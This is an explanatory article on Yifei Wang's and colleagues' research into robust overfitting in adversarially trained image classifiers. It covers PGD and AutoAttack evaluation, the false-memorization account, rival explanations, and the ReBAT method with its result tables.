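# Yifei Wang's research on adversarial training and robust overfitting

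## What is robust overfitting, and what has Yifei Wang studied about it?

Yifei Wang is a machine-learning researcher who has worked at Peking University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of Wang's early work concerns adversarial training, which teaches image classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to their input. Past a certain point in this training, the classifier keeps improving against attacks on its training images but gets worse against attacks on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a lost balance between the two algorithms that make up adversarial training, and proposed a modified method called ReBAT that largely removes the overfitting. Also in 2023, Rundong Luo, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang studied how data augmentation affects robust training without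 labels, which led to a method called DYNACL.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to see, and it often works on images that the model had classified correctly. Researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most the attacker may change any pixel value. The usual budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks.

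The best-established defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\bar{x},y)}\Big[\max_{\|x-\bar{x}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big]$$

Here x̄ is an original image, y its correct label, x the altered image and f_θ the classifier with weights θ. The loss ℓ increases as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging alteration to each image within the budget, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average loss over the data low under those alterations. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no attack within the budget can make the classifier mislabel it.

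Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by starting a simple search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached had very similar heights, which is good evidence that the search rarely misses a much worse alteration of the kind it can find, though it doesn't rule one out.

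The search in question is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one step:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that has gone beyond the budget back within it.

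Adversarial training alternates between an attack algorithm, which alters the inputs, and a training algorithm, which updates the weights. In the standard set-up that Wang and colleagues used, each round processes a batch of 128 training images. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around each image and takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255. (Ten such steps could move a pixel value 20/255 from where it started, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.) The training algorithm then makes a single update to the weights that lowers the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels. The attack uses the updated classifier to compute adversarial examples for the next batch. These repeated attacks make the method slow. A run of 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, took Wang and colleagues about three days and 14 hours on one graphics card.

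### How researchers measure robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack makes any defence look good, and several published defences have failed when other researchers tried stronger attacks on them.

Two attacks appear often in this literature, PGD-20 and AutoAttack. PGD-20 is the procedure above with twenty steps. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which works without gradients. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four. Using several attacks is more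 reliable because, as Croce and Hein found, one can fail dramatically on a classifier where another works well. AutoAttack also has no settings to tune, so the designer of a defence cannot accidentally choose weak ones. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences, and covered more than 120 of them according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

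### The discovery of robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. As is common, they cut the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, during training, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on the training images kept falling.

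Robust accuracy also dropped on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, it dropped from 37.3% to 14.5% even with the budget halved to 4/255. The ImageNet drop is clear, but its size is uncertain because the final figure varied widely from epoch to epoch.

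Wang and colleagues measured the effect again for plain adversarial training, this time with AutoAttack as well as PGD-20. They trained for 200 epochs and compared each run's final checkpoint with its best one, which had the highest PGD-20 accuracy on a separate validation set. PreActResNet-18 is a fairly small 18-layer image network, and WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger one. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

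| Dataset and network | Natural accuracy, best → final (%) | PGD-20, best → final (%) | AutoAttack, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 81.61 → 84.67 | 52.51 → 46.20 | 47.51 → 42.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.38 → 87.04 | 56.62 → 48.54 | 51.94 → 45.87 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 55.94 → 56.39 | 29.74 → 22.47 | 24.84 → 19.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 45.29 → 48.70 | 21.86 → 17.54 | 17.29 → 14.19 |

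In the first row, the final model correctly classifies about 300 more of the 10,000 unaltered test images than the best checkpoint, but it withstands AutoAttack on 520 fewer. This loss of robustness does not show in its performance on the training images. In a longer run of 1,000 epochs with the same network, robust accuracy on the training set rose to 94.67%.

This surprised people because it rarely happens in ordinary deep learning. A large network can fit its training set perfectly, and can even memorise random labels, yet when it trains on real labels its test accuracy usually holds steady or improves as training continues. The natural accuracies in the table, measured on clean images, also rise in every row, even though the same weight updates considerably reduce accuracy under attack.

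The usual methods for reducing overfitting did not help much either. Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, masking a patch of each training image (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup). With the best settings they found, the models finished with between 44.8% and 51.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, gave 53.1%. Larger networks were more robust overall but still lost robust accuracy late in training. Combining early stopping with a large set of extra images labelled by another classifier gave the only clear improvement, reaching 59.8%.

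Early stopping also explains some of the earlier progress that had been credited to better algorithms. TRADES, a well-known successor to plain adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, and Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping early. When they stopped plain adversarial training early too, with the same kind of network and the same attack, it reached 57.7%.

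Early stopping works well as a practical fix, but it leaves the cause of robust overfitting unexplained. It also loses the natural accuracy that further training would add, about three percentage points in the first row of the table.

### Robust and non-robust features

The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer builds on an idea from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a score for how furry the animal in it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that each feature averages zero over the data. The definitions are then:

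- A feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some ρ > 0, so that its value tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if $\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$ for some γ > 0, where δ ranges over all the changes within the budget. It still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has done its worst.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the second inequality fails for every γ ≥ 0.

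For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, ear shape is a robust feature because pointed ears still look pointed after every colour value shifts by 8 levels. Cat photographs might also tend to contain a faint, fine-grained pattern that people never notice. This pattern could predict "cat" quite well, but an attacker could erase it or replace it with a dog's pattern without exceeding the budget. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the classifier would learn to rely on both the ears and the pattern.

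Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered training images slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned each one to another class, and then relabelled the images to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images did well on normal test images with their normal labels. When the target classes were chosen at random, the visible content of the images could hardly have taught it to do this, so the small alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

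They also built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained model relies on. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with some robustness. On this view, adversarial training works by reducing the network's use of non-robust features. Wang and colleagues add that this stops working after the learning rate drops, when the trainer becomes able to memorise non-robust features in the training examples.

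*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2023) also questions the framework, challenging the idea that non-robust features are useful in general. Wang and colleagues report that these features do much worse than robust ones when transferred to self-supervised learning, where a model learns without labels, and that the robustness Ilyas and colleagues got from their specially built images does not hold up against AutoAttack. These findings are compatible with the account of robust overfitting, which only needs non-robust features to be useful for classification with labels. "Feature" in that account does not mean a general property of the visual world.

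### Wang's career and collaborators

Yifei Wang began studying applied mathematics at Peking University in 2013 and later studied machine perception. In 2019, Wang started a doctorate in applied mathematics there, supervised by Yisen Wang, Jiansheng Yang and Zhouchen Lin. Yifei Wang finished the doctorate in 2023 and joined MIT that December as a postdoctoral researcher with Stefanie Jegelka.

Wang has since moved to industry. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) both list Wang's affiliation as Amazon's AGI SF Lab, with a note that the work was done while Wang was at MIT. Both papers are about making large models more efficient to run, not adversarial training.

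In 2024 Wang said one aim of the research was to find systematic ways to build foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind many current systems) that withstand both deliberate attacks and real-world shifts in data. Wang's other stated interests were the theory of self-supervised learning and the inner workings of network architectures.

The computer-science bibliography dblp (entry *Yifei Wang 0001*) also lists work by Yifei Wang on robustness beyond robust overfitting. In a 2022 paper, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, Yang and Lin studied why adversarially trained classifiers can also generate images. The same year, Yichuan Mo and co-authors, including Yifei Wang, adapted adversarial training to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Two papers, with Qixun Wang (2022) and Shiji Xin (2023) as first authors, use or analyse adversarial training as a way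 to handle data shifts, where test images differ systematically from the training set. Zeming Wei and co-authors (2023) adjusted the training for each class separately to make robustness more even across classes. Yifei Wang's later work with Wei and others covers language models and the prompts that get around their safety training.

Nearly all of this is joint work, including the two central papers on adversarial training. Liangchen Li, of the University of Cambridge, contributed equally with Yifei Wang to the 2023 paper on robust overfitting, whose other authors are Yang, Lin and Yisen Wang. Luo is the first-named author of the paper on training without labels.

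## Why does lowering the learning rate make adversarially trained models less robust?

Adversarially trained models usually start to lose robustness soon after a cut in the learning rate. Wang and colleagues tested this link by cutting the rate at different epochs. Robust overfitting followed each time, while a run at a constant learning rate showed none. Ordinary training also uses learning rate cuts but hardly overfits, so they looked for the cause in the attacker, which only adversarial training has.

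### The balance between trainer and attacker

Their explanation treats adversarial training as a game between an attacker (the attack algorithm) and a trainer (the training algorithm). At a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy on the training images levels off. On this account, the attacker keeps adding non-robust features of a wrong class to each image, and the model uses the images' robust features to classify only some of them correctly. To do better, the trainer would also have to fit the added non-robust features, but its updates are too coarse for that at this learning rate.

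A lower learning rate makes the updates finer, which lets the trainer draw a more complicated boundary between the classes in the small region around each training image. The trainer can then memorize the features that the attacker adds, so attacks on the training images fail more and more often. The idea that small learning rates favour hard-to-fit patterns comes from a theoretical paper by Li, Wei and Ma (2019), which Wang and colleagues cite.

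This explanation assumes that attacks made during adversarial training contain features of the wrong class. To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked the training images, kept those that the model misclassified, and relabelled each with the class the model had predicted. They then continued with ordinary training on these relabelled images, starting from the same checkpoint. The resulting classifier reached more than 55% accuracy on unmodified test images with their correct labels. With random labels instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. So an attacked cat image that the model took for a dog did contain information about real dogs. Ilyas and colleagues had shown something similar for attacks on an ordinary classifier, and this experiment extends it to a model in the middle of adversarial training.

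The next experiment tested the memorization directly. The researchers attacked the model from epoch 60 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and fooled it on 78.38% of the training images. They then tested the successful attacks on models from epoch 150 onwards. Without a cut in the learning rate, these later models classified fewer than 25% of the attacked images correctly, compared with most of them after a cut. The run without a cut is an important control because any later model differs from the epoch-60 model and might resist old attacks for that reason alone. The improvement did not carry over to test images.

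### How memorized features help an attacker

Wang and colleagues argue that test robustness falls because the model learns false associations, which an attacker can use. Memorization that fails to generalize would explain why robustness stops improving, but not why it falls.

For example, before the learning-rate cut, the attacker adds non-robust dog features to a training image of a cat, and the model classifies the image as a dog. After the cut, the trainer fits the model to the altered image with its correct label, "cat". But the image still contains the dog features, so the model learns to associate some of them with the label "cat".

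Now take a test image of a dog. Before the cut, an attacker who wanted the model to classify it as a cat had to add cat features. After the cut, the attacker can add dog features of the kind that the model has come to associate with cats. These are much easier to find when the starting point is already a picture of a dog, so more attacks succeed. (The dog's robust features presumably still outweigh the false association when nobody has altered the image, which would fit with natural accuracy holding up.)

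The paper also defines false memorization formally. Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the set of features that the model can fit robustly on the training data with training settings $t$, meaning those with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\bar{x},y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\inf_{\|x-\bar{x}\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x)\Big]>0.$$

The model falsely memorizes a non-robust feature $f$ if $f\notin\mathcal{H}_{\text{before}}$ but $f\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{after}}$, where "before" and "after" refer to the learning-rate cut. Such a feature withstands attack on the training images but remains non-robust on new ones.

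### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues ran four further tests, all on CIFAR-10 with the small PreActResNet-18 network.

If memorizing non-robust features harms robustness, adding more of them to the training images should harm it further, mainly after the learning rate is cut. Wang and his coauthors tested this by altering the training images by at most 4/255, using PGD to lower the model's loss instead of raising it. Changes this small can only carry non-robust features. They then trained the epoch-100 model for ten more epochs on the altered images, with random noise of the same size as a control. With the learning-rate cut, larger alterations reduced test robustness more. Without the cut, the reduction was much smaller. This is good evidence that memorizing non-robust features is harmful, but it does not directly test the false association between cats and dogs, because changes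 that lower the loss probably strengthen features of the correct class.

In the second test, the researchers looked for the shortcut in attacks on test images. If an attacker can make a model label a dog "cat" by adding dog features, the altered image should contain few real cat features. The researchers attacked models that had begun to overfit, then ran the images that fooled them through the epoch-60 model, which had not yet learned the false associations. The epoch-60 model gave the same wrong label less often as overfitting in the attacked models got worse. This fits the prediction, but attacks may also transfer less well between models that differ more, which could explain part of the decline.

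The third test is the most specific. If the explanation is right, a model that often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the cut should mistake attacked test dogs for cats more often after it. For every pair of classes, the researchers compared the rate of the training error before the cut with the rise in the reverse test error after it. The correlation between the two grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero in the run without a cut. A general loss of robustness would also raise test errors, but it would not obviously produce this pattern.

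The fourth test, which follows from the third, uses the confusion matrix $A$, which counts how often the model assigns images of each class to each other class. Before the learning rate is cut, the matrix is asymmetric because some classes are easier to attack than others. If the old errors persist after the cut and the model also starts making the reverse errors, the matrix should become more symmetric. The distance between the matrix and its transpose, $\|A-A^\top\|_2$, was at least 350 before epoch 100 and at most 150 after epoch 200.

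Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of suddenly only delays the point at which it becomes low enough for memorization. With both cosine and linear schedules, the model still overfitted severely after about epoch 130, and the last three tests gave almost the same results as before. In separate runs that added weight averaging and began the gradual decay at epoch 100, AutoAttack accuracy dropped from 50.59% to 44.08% with the cosine schedule and from 50.67% to 44.63% with the linear one.

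Wang and colleagues support this explanation with experiments. They write that the training dynamics of real networks are hard to analyse, and leave the theory to future work. *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) provides the closest theoretical result. It proves that, for a two-layer network and simplified data, adversarial training converges to a model that resists attacks on its training images by memorizing them, and that classifies new images well when they are unaltered but fails when they are attacked. This shows that memorization can produce the gap between training and test robustness, but not that lowering the learning rate triggers it.

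### Why overfitting peaks at a medium attack strength

If overfitting comes from an imbalance between the trainer and the attacker, its severity should depend on both. Wang and colleagues first fixed the attacker's perturbation limit at 8/255 and varied the learning rate's decay factor from 1 (no decay) to 20. Overfitting got worse as the decay factor increased.

They then kept the trainer fixed and varied the training attack from none to 25 PGD steps with a budget of 20/255. Overfitting grew up to a budget of about 10/255 and then shrank, whereas earlier researchers had expected it to keep growing with attack strength. Wang's team argues that a weak attacker adds few non-robust features, so memorizing them does little harm, while a very strong attacker adds features that the trainer cannot memorize even at the lower learning rate. On this account, ordinary training avoids this overfitting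 because no attacker adds harmful features.

There is a simpler possible reason for the decline on the right-hand side. Models trained against very strong attacks might just underfit, so that they learn less of everything and have less robustness to lose. A related experiment helps to separate the two readings. The researchers used weight averaging and strengthened the training attack only after the learning-rate cut, then measured robustness at the usual 8/255:

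| Training budget after the cut | Natural accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 83.50 | 49.89 → 43.83 |
| 12/255 | 78.17 | 50.99 → 47.66 |
| 16/255 | 69.51 | 49.58 → 48.53 |

The best robust accuracy hardly changes, so a lower peak cannot explain why the later drop shrinks from about six points to one. But natural accuracy at the best checkpoint falls by 14 points, which means that the strongest attack also keeps the model from learning useful features. The researchers described the result of combining stronger attacks with ReBAT, their remedy for overfitting, as "an underfitting state". The balance and underfitting explanations also overlap, since a trainer that cannot memorize the attacks is underfitting them by definition. The balance explanation fits the results fairly well at 12/255, but underfitting is probably a large part of the explanation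 at 16/255.

### Are non-robust features real features?

The account relies on non-robust features, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* disputes that these features are generally useful. To test their usefulness, the researchers built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained models on each version in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise from images. They measured how well a linear classifier could use what each model had learned.

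Their score divides this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches on the original images, and takes the worst of the four results. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues, who tested only training with labels, had reported nearly equal usefulness for the two, 0.854 and 0.823. Attacks made against a model trained one way also rarely worked on models trained another way. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, similar to a hidden trigger planted in the data.

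Wang and colleagues reply in an appendix that their account only requires features to be useful for classification with labels, and that it also treats falsely memorized features as shortcuts. The reply is convincing within that limit, because the relabelling experiment tested this kind of usefulness. But it restricts the account to adversarial training with labels, so one cannot assume that the same features cause overfitting when a model learns without labels.

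### Rival explanation: losing features that classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) attribute robust overfitting to the model losing robust features that several classes share. This Wang is Yisen Wang, who also co-wrote the minimax-game paper. Wheels, for example, are shared by "automobile" and "truck", so a wheel on a car raises the scores of both classes. Standard training labels, however, give the correct class a probability of one and every other class zero.

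Early in training the loss is high, and using wheels to recognize a car helps reduce it. Once the loss is low, much of the remaining loss comes from the raised score for "truck", and the trainer can reduce that loss by giving wheels less weight. Test robustness then falls, because wheels still help the model tell a car from a frog or a ship when an image is under attack.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues worked out how much each learned feature contributes to the score of the correct class, using test images under attack. Averaging over a class $i$ gives a list of contributions $A_i$. They compared these lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities:

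$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right)$$

A high class attribution similarity means that the model relies heavily on shared features. On CIFAR-10, this similarity rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Similar declines appeared on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet and in a vision transformer, so the evidence is broader than that for false memorization. In a simplified linear model with three classes, adversarial training above a certain budget provably drops the shared features entirely, even though keeping them would improve robustness.

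Their own explanation for the inverted U is that very strong attacks prevent the model from learning shared features in the first place, which leaves fewer to lose. Consistent with this, CAS at the best checkpoint was lower with larger budgets, at 18.9 for 12/255 and 17.5 for 16/255. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.8% to 42.5% with a training budget of 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% with 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% with 16/255. But as a share of peak accuracy, these drops are almost equal, at 11%, 12% and 10%. In these runs, overfitting is milder with larger budgets mostly because the peak is lower, as the underfitting explanation would predict.

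This explanation is compatible with memorization, and Wei and colleagues say that the model also memorizes its training examples in the later stage. The evidence for shared features is mainly a positive correlation between CAS and robustness. Soft labels, which give the wrong classes some probability, reduce overfitting and keep CAS high. But Wang and colleagues also expect soft labels to help, because such labels weaken the false link between an attacked image and its label. The paired class errors are better evidence for memorization, since losing shared features would not obviously cause them.

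### Rival explanation: curvature and gradient noise

In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang look at the network's weights instead of the features in its images. Their explanation uses curvature and gradient noise. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Gradient noise is the random variation between weight updates that comes from using only a small batch of images for each update.

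Training is stable only where the curvature $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is the momentum, which sets how much of the previous updates carries over into the next. With the usual $\kappa=0.9$, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights in flat regions, and a cut lets them move into sharper ones. Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training has to enter such regions to reach a low loss.

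They derived an upper bound on the robust loss on new data. An important part of it is curvature multiplied by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the weights, summed over directions. Once training has settled at a given learning rate, this product is

$$\lambda\sigma^2=\frac{\eta\,\gamma}{1-\kappa}\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the variance of the gradient noise. Right after a tenfold cut in $\eta$, the curvature and noise have hardly changed, so the product drops sharply. This matches the brief jump in test robustness that follows the cut. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures then rose about fourfold and the noise about twofold. The product grew again, and test robustness fell. In ordinary training, curvature also rose after the first cut, but it dropped to nearly zero after the second.

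The explanation accounts for both the early gain in robustness and the later decline, while Wang and colleagues concentrate on the decline. But it depends on stronger assumptions, including that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution and that the loss is roughly quadratic around them. The measurements cover at most the 20 sharpest directions, and an upper bound can rise without the true loss rising.

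The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. A trainer that draws complicated boundaries around single images could well end up in a sharp region of the loss, and earlier researchers had noticed that the loss becomes sharper during robust overfitting. It is still unknown whether the sharp directions are the ones that store false associations.

### Evidence from 2026

Two papers from 2026 support memorization as a cause, though neither tests the false associations between classes. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) studied "student" models that learn from the predictions of a robust "teacher" model, and traced overfitting to training images that the student cannot learn robustly. Students lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak when the teacher was confident about these images, compared with 0.53 points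 when it was uncertain. In their theory, the student memorizes noise specific to individual images rather than features of another class.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on the hardest training images starts to rise after the learning-rate cut, just as test robustness starts to fall. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%. They explain this with "memorization features" that are robust on the training images but not on new ones. This explanation is very close to the 2023 definition of false memorization.

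## Can robust overfitting be prevented by weakening the trainer or strengthening the attacker?

If a cut in the learning rate gives the trainer an advantage over the attacker, the obvious remedies are to hold the trainer back after the cut or to strengthen the attacker. Wang and colleagues' main method, ReBAT (rebalanced adversarial training), holds the trainer back in two ways. A variant called ReBAT++ also strengthens the attacker.

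### How ReBAT works

ReBAT builds on weight averaging. Besides the model in training, which has weights θ, it keeps a copy with weights φ and updates the copy after every training step:

$$\varphi\leftarrow\gamma\,\varphi+(1-\gamma)\,\theta,\qquad \gamma=0.999$$

The copy is roughly an average of the model's weights over the last thousand updates, or about two and a half epochs. Such averages tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. But averaging alone does not stop robust overfitting, because the average deteriorates as the model does.

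ReBAT therefore uses the copy to steady the model itself, by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\ell_{\text{BoAT}}(x,y;\theta)=\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(x)\big)$$

Here x is an adversarial example, and the first term is the usual loss against the correct label y. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model and its copy give every class the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. The coefficient λ weights this second term. It was 1 for the small PreActResNet-18 and 0.5 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. The attack still uses PGD to raise the usual loss. Wang and colleagues took the idea from self-supervised learning, where some networks learn by predicting the outputs of their own running average.

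ReBAT also restrains the trainer with a much smaller learning rate decay factor. The usual factor of d = 10 takes the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100. ReBAT uses d = 1.5 on PreActResNet-18, which lowers the rate only to about 0.067, and d = 1.3 on WideResNet-34-10. The weight updates therefore shrink much less than usual.

After the cut, ReBAT++ also raises the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 and the number of PGD steps from ten to twelve. The test budget stays at 8/255. ReBAT++ uses d = 1.7 on the smaller network.

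### Robustness and its cost

Wang and colleagues compared ReBAT with several earlier methods that reduce robust overfitting. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), introduced by Wu, Xia and Yisen Wang in 2020, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update, so that training favours flat regions of the loss landscape. KD+SWA combines weight averaging with distillation, in which the model also learns from the predictions of two previously trained networks, one robust and one ordinary. MLCAT-WP, from 2022, also perturbs the weights. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with natural accuracy for the final checkpoint.

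| Method | PreActResNet-18: natural (%) | PreActResNet-18: AutoAttack, best → final (%) | WideResNet-34-10: natural (%) | WideResNet-34-10: AutoAttack, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging alone | 84.94 | 49.89 → 43.83 | 87.12 | 52.65 → 46.34 |
| KD+SWA | 84.48 | 49.82 → 49.37 | 88.21 | 53.59 → 53.55 |
| AWP | 80.62 | 50.09 → 49.85 | 85.61 | 53.32 → 53.38 |
| MLCAT-WP | not given | 50.70 → 50.32 | not given | 54.65 → 54.56 |
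| ReBAT | 81.91 | 51.13 → 51.22 | 85.52 | 54.78 → 54.80 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.85 | 51.49 → 51.39 | 81.59 | 54.80 → 54.91 |

ReBAT shows no robust overfitting here. The final figure can exceed the "best" one because the researchers chose the best checkpoint by PGD-20, not AutoAttack. But AWP had already nearly closed the gap between the two three years earlier, and so had KD+SWA. ReBAT improves on AWP's robust accuracy by about one point on the small network and about one and a half on the large one. Its lead over MLCAT-WP on the large network, 0.13 points at the best checkpoint, is too small to mean much. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error is about half a point, although comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise.

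ReBAT's results are consistent with its aim of restraining the trainer. After 200 epochs, its robust accuracy on the training images was 65%, compared with over 80% for plain adversarial training. ReBAT also reduced the gap between training and test robust accuracy from about 35 percentage points to about 9.

On PreActResNet-18, ReBAT reaches 81.91% natural accuracy, which is about the same as plain adversarial training at its best checkpoint but nearly three points lower than at its final checkpoint. ReBAT therefore removes the need for early stopping but doesn't recover the natural accuracy lost by stopping early.

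ReBAT++ gains too little robustness over ReBAT to justify its loss of accuracy on unaltered images. On the small network, its final model withstands AutoAttack on 17 more test images than ReBAT's but misclassifies 306 more unaltered ones. On the large network, it withstands the attack on 11 more images but misclassifies 393 more unaltered ones.

Distillation offers a better tradeoff between natural and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained ReBAT to imitate an ordinary, non-robust classifier. When the distillation term made up 40% of the loss, final natural accuracy rose to 83.64% and AutoAttack accuracy fell only to 50.99%. At 50%, they were 84.20% and 50.72%.

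ReBAT adds little computation per epoch. On one graphics card, an epoch took 136.2 seconds with ReBAT, 131.6 with plain adversarial training, 142.8 with AWP and 353.3 with MLCAT-WP. But ReBAT peaked at about epoch 170 instead of 110, so someone who would have stopped early anyway needs more total training time with ReBAT.

### Other datasets and networks

On CIFAR-100, ReBAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 27.60% at the best checkpoint and 27.29% at the end, compared with 25.16% and 25.01% for AWP. ReBAT's lead of more than two points is larger than its lead on CIFAR-10, even though accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about half as high.

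The results on Tiny-ImageNet are more mixed. ReBAT fell from 20.54% to 19.79%, while KD+SWA held steady at 19.46% and 19.51%. ReBAT++ did better, with 20.67% and 20.51%. The researchers also had to choose new settings for this dataset (a decay factor of 4, with λ = 2 after the first cut and λ = 10 after the second), so no single setting restores the balance everywhere.

ReBAT also helped two other network architectures on CIFAR-10. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 44.19% to 39.66% with plain adversarial training, but only from 47.24% to 47.13% with ReBAT. MobileNetV2 lost less than a point even with plain adversarial training, but ReBAT still raised its final accuracy from 45.27% to 47.35%.

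### Longer training with CutMix

CutMix is a data augmentation method that pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Wang and colleagues argue that such strong augmentation corrupts non-robust features, which are often fine local patterns, and so makes them harder to memorize.

Earlier researchers had combined CutMix with weight averaging. On WideResNet-34-10 this combination still overfitted, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 55.11% at the best checkpoint to 53.60% at the end of training. ReBAT with CutMix had the highest accuracy in the comparison, with 55.75% at its best checkpoint and 55.72% at the end.

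On the smaller network, CutMix lowered robustness at first, probably because the model underfitted the harder images. Wang and colleagues therefore extended training from 200 to 500 epochs. Final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.22% to 51.32% with ReBAT, but only from 49.59% to 49.70% with weight averaging alone. This shows that adversarial training can keep improving over a long run, as ordinary training does. The practical gain was only 0.1 percentage points, though, because ReBAT without CutMix had already reached 51.22% after 200 epochs.

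### Which change prevents the overfitting?

Wang and colleagues varied the decay factor and the weight of the extra loss term separately. All runs used PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight averaging. The figures are AutoAttack accuracy, written as best → final.

| Decay factor | No extra term | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80 → 50.75 | 50.74 → 50.65 | 50.31 → 50.30 |
| 1.5 | 50.81 → 50.58 | 51.13 → 51.22 | 50.52 → 50.50 |
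| 4 | 50.38 → 46.95 | 50.87 → 47.88 | 51.00 → 49.02 |
| 10 | 49.89 → 43.83 | not given | not given |

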